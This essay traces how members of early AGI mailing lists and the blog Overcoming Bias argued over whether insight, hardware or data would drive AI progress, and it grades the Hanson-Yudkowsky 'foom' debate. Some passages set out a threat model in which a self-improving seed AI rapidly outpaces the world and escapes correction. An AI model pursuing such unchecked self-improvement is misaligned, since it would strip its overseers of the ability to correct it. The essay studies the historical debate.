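# How well early AGI enthusiasts predicted what would drive AI progress

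## The mailing lists and the questions their members argued over

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. From the mid-1990s to about 2010, few university researchers were willing to discuss it publicly, and much of the public debate about how to build it took place among enthusiasts on three mailing lists (Extropians, SL4 and the AGI list) and a blog, Overcoming Bias. Their members disagreed about what would drive progress in AI, who would achieve it, and whether the result would be safe. Some of them later founded organisations that work on these problems today. Their messages are dated, and most of the later ones are still public, so readers can compare what the members expected with what happened.

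### Three lists and a blog

The Extropians list is the oldest of the four, and AI was one of its many subjects. Extropians were technological optimists, many of them libertarians, who hoped that science would extend life indefinitely and expand the human mind. According to *The Subculture*, an account of the movement, Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1990, as the community grew from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred, and the institute hosted the email list. A 1995 Ottawa Citizen profile mentions T-shirts, a handshake and the greeting "Upward and Outward!", along with cryonics, nanotechnology and the economics of Friedrich Hayek.

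*An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a searchable copy that a programmer built with the help of an AI model, initially held about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 people over roughly eight years, or about 45 a day. The writers included the economist Robin Hanson, the cryptographer Hal Finney, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Eugen Leitl, a chemist in Munich who wrote often about hardware. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer born in 1979, was among the youngest.

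By 1999 some members wanted less talk and more work. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, listed three complaints he kept hearing about the Extropians list: too little discussion of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. His remedy was a restricted list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity, the point at which minds smarter than ours take over making further progress. SL4 followed a year later, and the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates its first email to 6 February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how startling a future technology is. A member who came over from the Extropians list recalls, in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, that people there discussed all kinds of wild ideas "but the big one was AGI." SL4 had few regulars, and its website advertised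 a chat room with "a dozen or more people".

Several SL4 members were trying to build AGI themselves. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician, led the AI work at the company Webmind until it collapsed in April 2001. In February 2002, he posted *New Novamente team members sought* (Goertzel, 2002) on SL4 to recruit people for his next project. He named three others on the list who were moving in roughly the same direction: Yudkowsky; Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel; and Peter Voss, the founder of a small company in California. Goertzel also started the AGI list for people designing such systems. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, argued with Yudkowsky about machine ethics on these lists.

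The term AGI more or less comes from this circle. Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he was editing a book "in 2002 or so" under the working title "Real AI", asked friends for something less provocative, and took Legg's suggestion of "Artificial General Intelligence". Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had already used the phrase in 1997. Goertzel's date may also be slightly late, since Voss (2001), in *Artificial General Intelligence Workshops*, offered the Extropians an introduction to his company's "AGI model" on 23 December 2001.

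The blog Overcoming Bias came last, in 2006. Its best-known writers, Hanson and Yudkowsky, argued there at length in 2008 over "foom", a jump in one AI's ability that takes weeks or less and leaves the rest of the world behind. Their posts later became a book, which also contains guest posts by James Miller and Carl Shulman.

Several institutions came out of these circles. In July 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), initially to build a self-improving AI. Yudkowsky's essays for Overcoming Bias became the founding texts of the forum LessWrong. Goertzel and a partner, Bruce Klein, held a workshop in Bethesda in 2006 that grew into an annual AGI conference. In 2010, as TIME recounts, Legg founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Google bought it four years later.

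### AI at the turn of the century

AI began in the 1950s with human-level thinking as its goal. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Pei Wang (2007), a researcher who later ran the AGI field's journal, writes that the ambitious early projects "all failed to achieve it" and that most of the field turned to narrower problems in the 1970s and 1980s. Goertzel took his doctorate in mathematics partly because computer science departments offered only narrow AI. He told Muehlhauser (2013), in the interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that he discovered only at the 2006 workshop how many AI researchers had been "secretly harboring AGI interests" because they feared for their reputations. In an August 2002 post, *RE: Nightline comments on AI*, one Extropian wrote that there were thousands of AI researchers but only a handful of AGI researchers.

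The impressive abilities that a newcomer could see in AI programs were ones that somebody had written in. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching some 200 million positions a second and judging them by rules that its engineers had tuned with a grandmaster's help. The Cyc project had been paying people since 1984 to type in common-sense facts one by one. Neural networks, programs that adjust their own internal numbers in response to examples, could read the digits on a bank cheque, but hardly anything they did resembled reasoning. It was natural to conclude that the missing piece was a better program, which a clever enough programmer could write. But Deep Blue also ran on hundreds of special-purpose chips, so people who thought speed was what mattered could cite the same match.

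### Compute, algorithms and data

A driver of progress is anything whose increase makes AI systems more capable. A system that learns has three direct drivers. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run it, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The algorithm is the procedure by which it learns, and the data are the examples it learns from. People and money also matter, but mostly because they produce or buy these three.

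A small neural network that learns to read handwritten digits might have 100,000 adjustable numbers and 50,000 labelled pictures to learn from. As a rule of thumb, learning from one picture takes about six operations for each adjustable number, or 600,000 operations. One pass through the pictures takes 30 billion operations, and twenty passes take 600 billion. A late-1990s desktop computer running 100 million operations a second would need 6,000 seconds, or an hour and forty minutes.

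There are three ways to do better. A computer ten times as fast finishes in ten minutes. A better algorithm might reach the same accuracy after five passes instead of twenty, which saves as much as a computer four times as fast. This factor of four is usually called the compute-equivalent gain. More pictures, especially of odd handwriting, would let the network read digits it now gets wrong, but each extra picture also takes more compute. That is one reason it is hard to divide the credit among the drivers. They are separate, but an increase in one often helps only when another increases too.

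A hand-written program fits this scheme poorly. It may need little compute and no training data, because its author supplies the knowledge. Someone who expected AGI to be such a program had little reason to watch the price of chips or the growth of the web.

### Four disputes

Most of what the members said about the road to AGI bears on one of four questions.

Members disagreed about whether AGI would come from insight or from compute. Some thought that it needed a few new ideas and that ordinary computers would then be enough, or nearly enough. Others thought that no idea would help much until hardware approached the brain's capacity. One could also believe in many small ideas, or in a slow accumulation of knowledge, and members were arguing over big and small insights as early as 1998. Goertzel's advertisement is an example of confidence in design. He had a 300-page manuscript and a "fairly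 complete mathematical design", and his team had programmed about a fifth of the design. He asked for programmers, a mathematician, an expert on programming languages and a cognitive scientist, but not for faster machines or data.

Members disagreed about whether a small team could build AGI or whether it would take an industry. Webmind had employed up to 45 people on its AI over three years, which Goertzel later decided was too many. His new team had eight, and he thought another five to ten excellent people could cut the time needed to finish and test the system from 3–5 years to 1–2. Hanson expected AI to advance as most technology does, through many firms that each add a part and trade with one another.

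The members also disagreed about whether to publish their designs. Goertzel kept his code closed because investors disliked open source and because managing outside volunteers would take time he did not have, though he added that enough money could change his mind. Adrian Tymes, a software developer, took the opposite view. In an April 2001 message that survives in Arctic Fox's reply, *Re: Making HAL Your Pal* (2001), he told Yudkowsky that publishing notes detailed enough for a stranger to build the system was "a practical prerequisite" to building it at all. Both men were arguing about what would get the work done. Whether a published design might be dangerous was a separate question that depended on the fourth dispute.

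That dispute was over whether an AGI would be safe by default and, if not, whether its makers could build safety in. Yudkowsky used the term Friendly AI for AI designed so that its goals stay good for people. He came to believe that an AGI would be dangerous unless somebody solved this problem first. *My Recollection* says that its author was eventually persuaded, but that "some remain unconvinced to this day." Yudkowsky had been less worried in 1999, when his charter described the Singularitarians as people who wanted the Singularity "as fast as possible".

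The four answers tend to go together. If a few insights are enough, a small team might have them, a rival might steal them, and an AI that could find more of them might improve too quickly for anyone to correct its mistakes. But a person could accept one of these claims and reject the next. In October 2000, Yudkowsky reported in *Re: 'friendly AI' research* that Goertzel, who was as confident in his own design as anyone, imagined an AI that grew slowly and worked "within the context of a human economy". Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him otherwise. Sixteen months later, Goertzel was describing Novamente as a "seed AI", a starting program meant to improve itself until it surpassed its makers, and one "capable of initiating a hard takeoff", an older term for foom. Yudkowsky's arguments may or may not have caused the change, but because of it, quotations from Goertzel on this point need dates.

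Some of the same people still debate these questions. In January 2026, Voss introduced an online debate between Yudkowsky, More and two other veterans of the Extropians list, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), Yudkowsky now regards Friendly AI as a failed project because nobody can see how today's systems work inside, while others on the panel argued that not building AGI is the greater risk.

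### What survives of the archives

The Extropians list opened in 1991, but its public archive has nothing before 1996, and the messages from its first years are almost entirely lost. Harvey Newstrom, an early member, explained in June 1999 that the list had once been open only to paying subscribers, that its rules forbade copying messages to outsiders, and that nobody had archived the early days. In his reply, *Re: Nextropians*, Yudkowsky (1999) compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. A few traces survive elsewhere. In June 1994 a subscriber, Wilson, forwarded the list's own statistics to the Cypherpunks, a list about cryptography. They showed 24 messages between 23 May and 3 June, but he was joking about how quiet the list had become, so the number is a poor guide to normal traffic.

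The old list ran into technical trouble and its members moved to a new one, extropy-chat, whose archive starts about a year and a half after the old one stops, leaving another gap. The searchable copy now includes both archives and holds 256,000 messages from twenty years, although most of the web links in the older messages are dead. SL4 survives on a mirror site that puts each message on its own page. This is awkward enough to read that the AI researcher Ngo (2021), in *SL4 in more legible format*, offered to pay for a single readable file. SL4 members also talked in the chat room, which the list archive does not cover.

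When a dated message and a later memory disagree, the message is better evidence. Goertzel has written that he started the AGI list in 2004, but in surviving messages from November 2002, he and others were already comparing AGI designs on a list. Even documents from the time contain errors. Yudkowsky's charter dates the launch of the Singularitarian list to Sunday 11 March 1999, and the MIRI timeline repeats that date, but he announced the list on 5 April for a launch on 11 April, which was in fact a Sunday.

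Much of the material was also private from the start. Yudkowsky asked Singularitarians to treat each other's posts as semi-confidential, and Goertzel showed his design only to people who had signed a nondisclosure agreement. The archives therefore contain far more opinions about how to build AGI than actual designs.

### How to score an old opinion

With a quarter of a million messages to choose from, anyone can find a prediction that came true. It is fairer to judge a position by how little later events would have surprised someone who believed it.

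Suppose that in 2000 one person gave a 50% chance that large companies would be leading the field 25 years later, and another, who trusted in small teams, gave it 10%. If large companies do lead, the first view gains credibility relative to the second by a factor of five (0.5 divided by 0.1). If they do not, the second gains by a factor of only 1.8 (0.9 divided by 0.5). A bold claim gains more credibility when it is right about something unlikely and loses more when it is wrong, while a view vague enough to fit any outcome gains almost none from whatever happens.

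Members seldom attached probabilities to what they wrote, so the comparison is usually a rough estimate of which of two believers would have been more surprised, and whether by a little or a lot. Hindsight can bias even that estimate. The rule also applies to positions rather than people, which matters because members changed their minds. Yudkowsky, for example, would have been surprised by different things in 1999 than in 2003.

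## What list members wrote about insight, hardware and data

From 6 to 20 September 1998, members of the Extropians list discussed the Singularity as the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had described it. According to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson organized the discussion and invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and anyone could join in during those two weeks. Hanson and Yudkowsky were soon arguing about whether past progress in AI had come from a few large insights or many small ones, and they were still arguing about it in 2008. If a few large insights had never produced much of the field's progress, there would be less reason to believe the insight claim, which holds that a few new ideas, more than hardware or data, stand between us and AGI.

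### Half a dozen insights on one page

Hanson reasoned from other cases of growing intelligence, especially the growing abilities of human societies. In a reply of 8 September, Yudkowsky quoted the lessons Hanson drew from them. Hanson argued that smarter creatures are better at making any given improvement, but they make the easy, valuable ones first, so the next ones are harder. He also argued that the whole economy improves together, rather than a single creature improving itself alone. Because large, easy improvements are very rare, he wrote, most growth comes from small ones that add up. He thought that people who had tried to write AI programs had learned much the same lessons.

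Yudkowsky thought the history of AI supported the opposite view. He saw "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures", and named five: HEARSAY II, a speech-understanding program from the 1970s; David Marr's theory of vision; neural networks; Copycat, a program that solved analogy puzzles made of letters; and EURISKO. He made an exception for some fields, such as speech recognition, where he thought the principles were right and progress was slow because computers were slow.

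Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, created EURISKO around 1980. It ran on heuristics, which are rules of thumb such as "look at extreme cases". Lenat stored these rules in the same form as the things they were about, so the program could apply its rules to other rules, keep the variants that worked and drop the rest. In 1981 he won a national tournament of a space-war game with a fleet he had designed with EURISKO's help. Yudkowsky took the program seriously as an ancestor of seed AI, and wrote in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) that Lenat had taken "a real (albeit tiny) risk" in switching it on, since nobody had yet seen what such a program would do.

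Lenat went on from EURISKO to Cyc, the project that paid people to type in common-sense facts. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, thought that anyone who admired EURISKO ought to notice why Lenat made this move. On his reading, Lenat believed that researchers had already found most of the big wins and that progress now depended on collecting many small pieces of knowledge. Hanson also argued that if half a dozen insights accounted for most of the progress in AI, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who read and understood it would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He thought this was plainly false, and concluded that most of what a good AI programmer knows must be small insights that take years to learn.

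Yudkowsky answered the same day by stating general relativity in two sentences: gravity is a curvature of space-time, and an object in free fall follows a straight line through it. Understanding that statement takes years. He then summarized each of his five AI systems in one line. The line for neural networks was to capture a pattern in many small, trainable elements instead of programming it explicitly. The line for EURISKO was that heuristics that work in any domain can also improve heuristics.

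This is a good answer to Hanson's test as he had worded it. A short sentence can take years to absorb, so the length of the page is a poor measure of how much a programmer has to know. But the example also helps Hanson. General relativity takes years to learn because it rests on a great deal of earlier mathematics and physics. Yudkowsky himself described science as a lot of small insights, some medium ones and a few large ones, and someone who knew only the large ones could not do much with them. Yudkowsky also cited a biologist's finding that adaptation needs few major mutations while the number of minor ones rises exponentially, which fits Hanson's view at least as well as his own.

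On Cyc, Yudkowsky wrote, "Lenat's wrong." He said the project had failed all its major goals, so Lenat had succeeded with one big insight and then failed with many smaller ones. Neither man offered figures, and late that evening another member, John Clark, asked whether anybody knew how Cyc was getting on. Even if Cyc had failed, that would be weak evidence for big insights. Yudkowsky accepted that common-sense knowledge might be important but objected to the way Cyc stored it, as a network of linked facts. If that format was the problem, a better way of taking in small pieces of knowledge might still work.

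Clark also pointed out that the size of the insights did not determine how fast they would come, and asked what would happen if AI needed a billion small ones but the rate of discovery rose astronomically. A person could therefore agree with Hanson about the past and still expect an explosion.

A week later Hanson asked what evidence could decide the matter. He listed about ten processes, including economic growth, the growth of cities, animal learning and progress in AI research, and asked which of them Yudkowsky would accept as relevant. If the answer was none, he asked Yudkowsky to state his theory concisely and say what supported it. "None, of course," Yudkowsky replied. He said that he had written a design called *Coding a Transhuman AI* and did not need analogies, and that the valid reasons for his view were "accessible only through technical knowledge". Readers could check little of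 this, because nobody had built the design and Yudkowsky had just rejected the history of AI as evidence, though he had relied on it the week before. In his reply of 10 September, however, he had said specifically that the main gap was symbol formation, roughly how a program comes to have concepts, and that the next obstacle would be the ability to design its own architecture.

Hanson had argued that a programmer with a list of possible changes to an AI's architecture tries the most promising ones first, so the gains shrink further down the list. In *AI big wins*, sent on 1 October, Yudkowsky (1998) accepted that any one list would probably behave this way. But he argued that an AI that had just become more intelligent could write a new list, with ideas it could not have had before, and that an AI that couldn't do this would be stuck. Hanson's argument therefore still largely applied to human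 research, since human researchers do not become much more intelligent from one project to the next. From then on, Yudkowsky's case for sudden progress rested mainly on what a self-altering program would do, which no evidence from 1998 could test.

### Hardware to search with

In *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas*, Leitl (2000), the chemist in Munich, named two bottlenecks: hardware with enough speed and memory, and a way to "program" that hardware so that it acted intelligently. He thought the two were linked, because a machine's layout suits some kinds of program and rules out others.

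He wanted to start by using existing machines to search for a general method, with hints from neuroscience and artificial life (the study of lifelike behaviour in simulations). The system would start improving its own hardware and software together only after that, and he warned that people should do this part "very, very carefully".

The search would work by evolution. Leitl imagined a large network of simple units, each of which stores some information and influences the units connected to it. The network turns sensor readings into movements. An artificial genome specifies what the units do, how they are wired at birth and how the wiring changes with experience. The experimenter makes many variants, lets each one control a creature, keeps the ones that do best, mutates their genomes and repeats the process. Leitl wanted the mutation rule to evolve too, so that the process could learn which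 parts of the genome were worth changing.

Leitl also worked out what hardware to run it on. He thought the hardware used by Hugo de Garis, a researcher who was evolving circuits to control a small robot, was "quite puny". Leitl would have bought signal-processing chips, which were cheap in volume, and wired them together in a cubic grid. A thousand of them would hold about a gigabyte of fast memory, draw 2–5 kilowatts and fit in the space of a large PC tower. That would be enough for a billion one-byte cells, each updated perhaps a hundred times a second, for a total of 100 billion updates a second.

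By July 2001 Leitl was more emphatic. Members were discussing Flare, a programming language for AI work, and he thought many of them had misunderstood what building a seed AI would involve. He wrote that it would be "a number crunching project" that needed a great deal of hardware, even by the standards of machines a decade away. Proving theorems and playing chess took little computing power by comparison. He expected special-purpose chips, very fast memory, and many nodes with fast links between them, with several creatures evolving together in a simulated world.

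Leitl was much closer on the hardware AI would need than on the method it would use. The machine in Leitl's description resembles the clusters of specialized chips on which companies now train AI systems. But the method described was selection, while today's training relies mostly on gradient descent, which calculates from each error how to adjust every number in a network. Selection supplies much less information, because it shows only that one creature did better than another.

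Five hours before Leitl's post of October 2000, J. R. Molloy had argued the opposite, that the bottleneck was software. Both men were responding to the Australian writer Damien Broderick, who had suggested that AI might depend on brute-force growth in computing power. Molloy wrote that more than half of all people have an IQ of around 100 or above, but only a tiny percentage can do calculus. In the same way, he argued, supercomputers had plenty of raw power, but nobody knew how to teach them to learn on their own. His comparison supports a slightly different conclusion, that computers lacked training rather than better programs, because people learn calculus through lessons and practice. Molloy partly saw this himself, and ended by suggesting that massively parallel neural computers might work out for themselves how to learn.

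Other members also thought software mattered more than hardware. In December 1999 they discussed Blue Gene, a supercomputer that IBM planned to run at 10^15 operations a second. Dan Hook noted that this was a hundredth of the 10^17 that various people estimated for the brain, and concluded that "the hardware is willing, but the software is weak".

Mike Linksvayer pressed the point in April 2002. He said hardware was already 1,000 times faster than in the AI boom of the mid-1980s, and asked what researchers could do with another factor of 1,000 that they could not already do. Leitl disputed the number, because memory had not sped up nearly as much as processors. He argued that the first use of a lot of big machines is to find out how to use them. Clever approaches depend on clever people, whose number was not growing, whereas more computing power makes "stupid brute-force approaches" practical.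 Leitl was claiming that compute helps to produce algorithms as well as to run them, so better hardware would also partly relieve the shortage of algorithms. He gave no example of this happening in AI, and his only answer to Linksvayer's question was that with a 1,000-node cluster on his desk he could go to places he couldn't go now.

### Thirty-two processors

Yudkowsky believed that hardware mattered, but that more computing power could make up for less understanding, and vice versa. He wrote in *Creating Friendly AI* that nobody knew how much computing power an AI needed, and that it probably depended on how smart the researchers were. Others expected AI to arrive when computing power reached a fixed threshold, the power of a human brain. Yudkowsky thought the intelligence needed to build an AI was far above human level but fell slowly as computers improved, and that AI would arrive when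 it fell to the level of the best current project. He thought that if one computer had a thousand times the power of a brain, somebody might even create an AI by accident.

He also applied this to evolution, Leitl's favourite method. He called it "a tool for turning brute computational force into intelligence", and thought it an ineffective one. But it was popular among academics, and he worried that an evolutionary project with ten times the money and hardware might beat smarter researchers who had less.

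Yudkowsky gave low estimates of the computing power his own approach would need. In February 1999, he wrote that a single supercomputer might run a seed AI in 2020 at the earliest, and that Beowulf, a way of linking ordinary computers so that they work as one, might do so in 2010. If somebody could link up a substantial part of the Internet, "we could do it right now, if we had the software." Two years later he told the list that the Internet already had enough computing power for an AI beyond human level. He also argued that a human-level AI would be worth having even if it ran a million times too slowly, because it could rewrite its own code and next year's hardware would run it faster. Billy Brown, another Extropian, expected robots and virtual reality to need much more processing power than a seed AI would.

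During the Blue Gene discussion, Yudkowsky wrote that the real trouble would come if programmers could not develop the design without the hardware. This is close to Leitl's point that people need big machines to find out what to do with them.

The most precise of these early figures is the least useful. On 16 August 2001, Charles Hixson (2001) wrote in *The Dazzle Effect* that a seed AI needed at least 32 processors running at 2 GHz, a figure he thought he had read in *Creating Friendly AI*. He estimated that twice this minimum would cost around $10,000 by the end of the year, and that by the middle of 2002 any reasonably profitable business could own enough computing power for an AI.

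Within two hours Leitl mocked the figure: "Why not 42 processors? Or 420, or 2783144711?" He explained that a thinking machine would be short of memory bandwidth, so attaching more processors to the same memory would not help. Later that day Yudkowsky wrote that he had plucked the figure "out of thin air" because he needed an example, and had chosen it so that a project could build the machine with the technology of the time. It described an AI under development, which was less than a finished seed AI and much less than a human-level one. If human-level hardware were that cheap, he added, "we probably really would have AI by now, software problem or no." If Hixson was right about the source, Yudkowsky's example had become a minimum requirement in two months, even though he was on the list and could correct the mistake.

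In the same message Yudkowsky restated the trade-off. He wrote that any profitable business could already buy enough hardware to start developing an AI if it knew what it was doing, and that this had probably been true in 1995. A business without that knowledge, he thought, would probably need substantially more hardware than there is in a human mind. He and Leitl both considered an extreme case, a Moon made of computronium, an imaginary material that computes as efficiently as physics allows. Leitl, the hardware enthusiast, said that getting it to think would still take "a whole lot of hard work". Yudkowsky doubted that it would take him a week, since with that much computing power he could simply let evolution run.

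### Learning takes over from hand-crafting

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the fullest case for hardware, in a journal article rather than a post. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argued that AI programs tend to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster computers. He measured speed in millions of instructions per second (MIPS) and said that faster machines also changed how people wrote programs.

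At 1 MIPS, the best programs for interpreting images were hand-crafted, because there was no computing power to waste. At 100 MIPS, a program could weigh its input against many hypotheses with many adjustable settings, and a learning procedure adjusted these better than "overburdened programmers" could. Programs that read printed text had followed this pattern. The good ones of the late 1980s ran at about 10 MIPS and used hand-built detectors for parts of letters, with very little learning. Later programs, running above 100 MIPS, could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the latest learned everything from data. Speech recognition also followed the pattern. Sphinx II, which a Carnegie Mellon group demonstrated in 1992, learned to detect words by training on hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers.

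Moravec found a similar pattern in biology. The human brain has 100 billion neurons, but the genome has only a few billion bits, too few to specify all the connections, so experience has to shape most of them. Robots would have an advantage because one robot's learning can be copied to another. He expected big factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robot's own, to work through large training sets under human supervision. The makers would then copy the results into any number of cheaper machines.

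He also argued that decades of faster computers had produced so little AI because researchers had not been using them. From 1960 to 1990, the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS, because budgets shrank and more groups had to share them. It then doubled every year and reached 500 MIPS by 1998, as machines began to read text and recognise speech. On this account, Linksvayer's factor of 1,000 was very recent and had already produced some results.

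Moravec estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS, because robot vision programs need about 1,000 MIPS to match the retina and the brain is about 100,000 times as large. The biggest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS, so by this measure Molloy was wrong to believe that they outperformed people in raw power. Yudkowsky's 32 processors would manage 64,000 MIPS at one instruction per clock cycle, about 1/1,500 of Moravec's estimate for the brain.

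Moravec's evidence doesn't isolate the effect of hardware, because several things were growing at once. Sphinx II had faster hardware than its predecessors, but it also had a learning method and the volunteers' recordings, without which it would have had nothing to learn from. Most of his examples also come from perception, where learning had obvious advantages, so a sceptic could accept them all and still doubt that progress in reasoning would follow. For chess, he did try to weigh the causes, listing a handful of good ideas, a store of openings and endings, well-tuned scoring and "especially" a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore.

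### Where the knowledge would come from

Moravec's argument depends on large training sets, but he did not treat them as hard to get. Hanson's small chunks of knowledge are perhaps closer to the modern idea that a lack of data can limit a system, though in his example, Cyc, people typed them in. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, divided the mind into many specialised processes on five levels, from code and the senses up to concepts, thoughts and deliberation. The paper, written for the book Goertzel was then calling "Real AI", is a plan for a design, and a more elaborate one than Yudkowsky's earlier talk of a few big wins would suggest.

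Goertzel expected his system, Novamente, to learn a good deal for itself. In a June 2002 discussion on SL4, somebody asked how an AI would absorb knowledge that nobody had spelled out. Goertzel replied that Novamente would learn abstract habits of thought much as it learned physical procedures, and that it would pick up many of them implicitly while interacting with others in shared environments. A few months earlier, in a passage that Christian Szegedy quoted, Goertzel had compared this with the human brain, where the low-level learning rules stay fixed and new ways of learning develop on top of them. He was relying on experience as a source of knowledge, but one system's interactions would provide much less data than a recorded archive of what millions of people have written.

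In a November 2009 post on SL4, Matt Mahoney came closer to treating data as something a project could run short of. Another member had suggested collecting training data by measuring a million neurons for a few hours, and Mahoney asked how that could be enough "when the human brain needs years of this kind of training data".

Posts like this one can prove that a named person held a view on a certain day, but they cannot show how many others agreed. The Extropians archive numbers its files in order, and about 77,000 numbers separate the exchange of September 1998 from Leitl's message of April 2002, so a selection of twenty messages from that period is about one in 4,000. The people who wrote most often were not necessarily typical. Silence is even harder to interpret. Members who appear to have said nothing about data may have thought it unimportant or too obvious to mention, or they may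 have discussed it in a thread that nobody has quoted since.

People who agreed about the driver could still disagree about the method, and some who agreed about learning disagreed about what held it back.

| Who, and when | Expected driver | Expected method |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson, 1998 | Many small insights and pieces of knowledge | Gradual accumulation across a whole economy |
| Yudkowsky, 1998–2002 | A few large insights, with compute as a costly substitute | A designed seed AI that rewrites itself |
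| Moravec, 1998 | Faster, cheaper computers | Learning from large training sets, then copying the result |
| Molloy, 2000 | Software | Parallel neural computers that discover how to learn |
| Leitl, 2000–2002 | Hardware, together with a search for ways to use it | Evolution in simulated worlds |
| Goertzel, 2002 | A good overall design | Learning through interaction in shared environments |
| Mahoney, 2009 | Training data, among other things | None given in this post |

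## Grading the debate between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky

Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed their argument in 2008, and it is easier to judge fairly than scattered mailing list messages because most of it is in one book. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts from late 2008, the transcript of a live debate in 2011 and several later essays. The book is about 700 pages long, and readers can check it for anything a grader left out.

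A pseudonymous LessWrong writer, 1a3orn, graded the debate in 2023 in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. Nobody could yet grade the main question, whether one AI will foom, so 1a3orn graded smaller claims that 15 years of evidence had some bearing on. For each claim, 1a3orn asked whether the evidence would have surprised Hanson's followers or Yudkowsky's more. Hanson came out slightly ahead, though 1a3orn could see a case for anything from a draw to an easy win for Hanson.

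### One project or a whole economy

Yudkowsky thought a single AI might leave the rest of the world behind within weeks or even hours. He argued that people improve their knowledge and tools using brains that stay the same, while an AI could rewrite the very algorithms it uses to make improvements.

He compared this to a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest has received $30 after three years, but one who uses it to buy more bonds earns interest on the interest, so the total grows exponentially. The equation changes from y = m·t, where the return y grows by a fixed amount m in each unit of time t, to dy/dt = m·y, where y grows in proportion to what has already accumulated. Yudkowsky argued that past rates of progress are a poor guide to the future because the future contains a feedback loop that the past lacked. He did not think anyone could predict a real AI by solving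 such equations.

The loop could also fizzle out. In a nuclear reactor, each neutron releases slightly more or slightly fewer than one new neutron on average. An average of 1.0006 multiplies the number of neutrons about 400-fold in 10,000 rounds, while an average of 0.9994 leaves only about one in 400. Yudkowsky expected self-improvement likewise to stop early, as EURISKO's had, or run away, because a steady pace in between would need an unlikely balance.

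Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools in secret until it can take over most industries. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who proposed something similar for computers in 1962, but did not plan to take over the world. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. A few years later he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI's output would feed back into the AI more strongly than the output of Engelbart's project fed back into the project.

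Hanson also distrusted the equations, because anyone can get growth that goes to infinity by picking two things that speed each other up and leaving out everything else. In practice dozens of factors interact, and the usual result is ordinary exponential growth. He did think the world economy might start growing 100 to 1,000 times faster sometime in the next century, but he expected many firms to share in that growth. He thought that even 20 insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness, for a total gain of about a million times, would be nowhere near enough for one project to overtake the world.

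### Five claims with a verdict

1a3orn worded each claim so that Yudkowsky would agree with it and Hanson would not.

| Claim | Who did better, according to 1a3orn |
|---|---|
| "Cyc is not a Promising Approach to Machine Intelligence" | Yudkowsky |
| "AI Comes Before Whole-Brain Emulations" | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| "AI Won't Be Able to Exchange Cognitive Content Easily" | Hanson |
| "Improvements in One AI Project Generally Won't Improve Another Much" | Hanson |
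| "Algorithms are Much More Important Than Compute for AI Progress" | Hanson |

In 2008 Hanson still admired Cyc, a database of hand-typed facts, and he expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge. Yudkowsky suggested replacing every English name in a program with a random symbol to see what the program could still do. He argued that Deep Blue would play chess as well as before, but Cyc could perhaps count and do little else. Hanson replied that the same treatment would ruin anybody's conversation. By 2011 he accepted that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong content or format. Yudkowsky clearly won this argument, since today's leading systems do not need Cyc's facts.

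One commenter on the grading thought Cyc should count against Hanson much more than a single claim would. The commenter argued that Hanson liked Cyc because he expected intelligence to need custom engineering for each skill. If that were true, deep learning, the training of large neural networks with many layers, should not have worked. Hanson's own words partly support the objection. In December 2008 he called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. GPT-3, the 2020 language model that is mostly one large network trained on text, would have badly surprised anyone who believed that.

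A whole-brain emulation is a detailed scan of a human brain that runs on a computer. Hanson thought emulations were slightly more likely than AI to arrive first, while Yudkowsky expected AI first. Both men gave very wide ranges of dates, so 1a3orn counted this as only a small point for Yudkowsky. The question matters more for Hanson's wider picture, in which emulations play a large part. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on a later round of the debate, says Hanson's position has become less relevant because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading. AI's progress since that essay has strengthened this conclusion.

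### Do improvements spread?

Yudkowsky doubted that AI systems could easily exchange what they had learned. Even two AIs running the same program might form their concepts of an apple separately, and their thoughts would then be "effectively written in a different language". Sharing would be harder still between AIs with different designs, and the designs he saw at AGI conferences had very little in common. Hanson answered that new technologies usually begin in a "dizzying variety of styles" and then settle on one, as cars did after the age of steam. He argued that commercial developers had more reason than visionaries to follow standards, and that standards would make sharing easier.

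Hanson was right about standards, since most leading systems are now Transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. 1a3orn also thought Hanson was right about sharing. Developers adapt language models to handle images, reuse networks others have trained, and can sometimes merge two related networks by averaging the numbers inside them.

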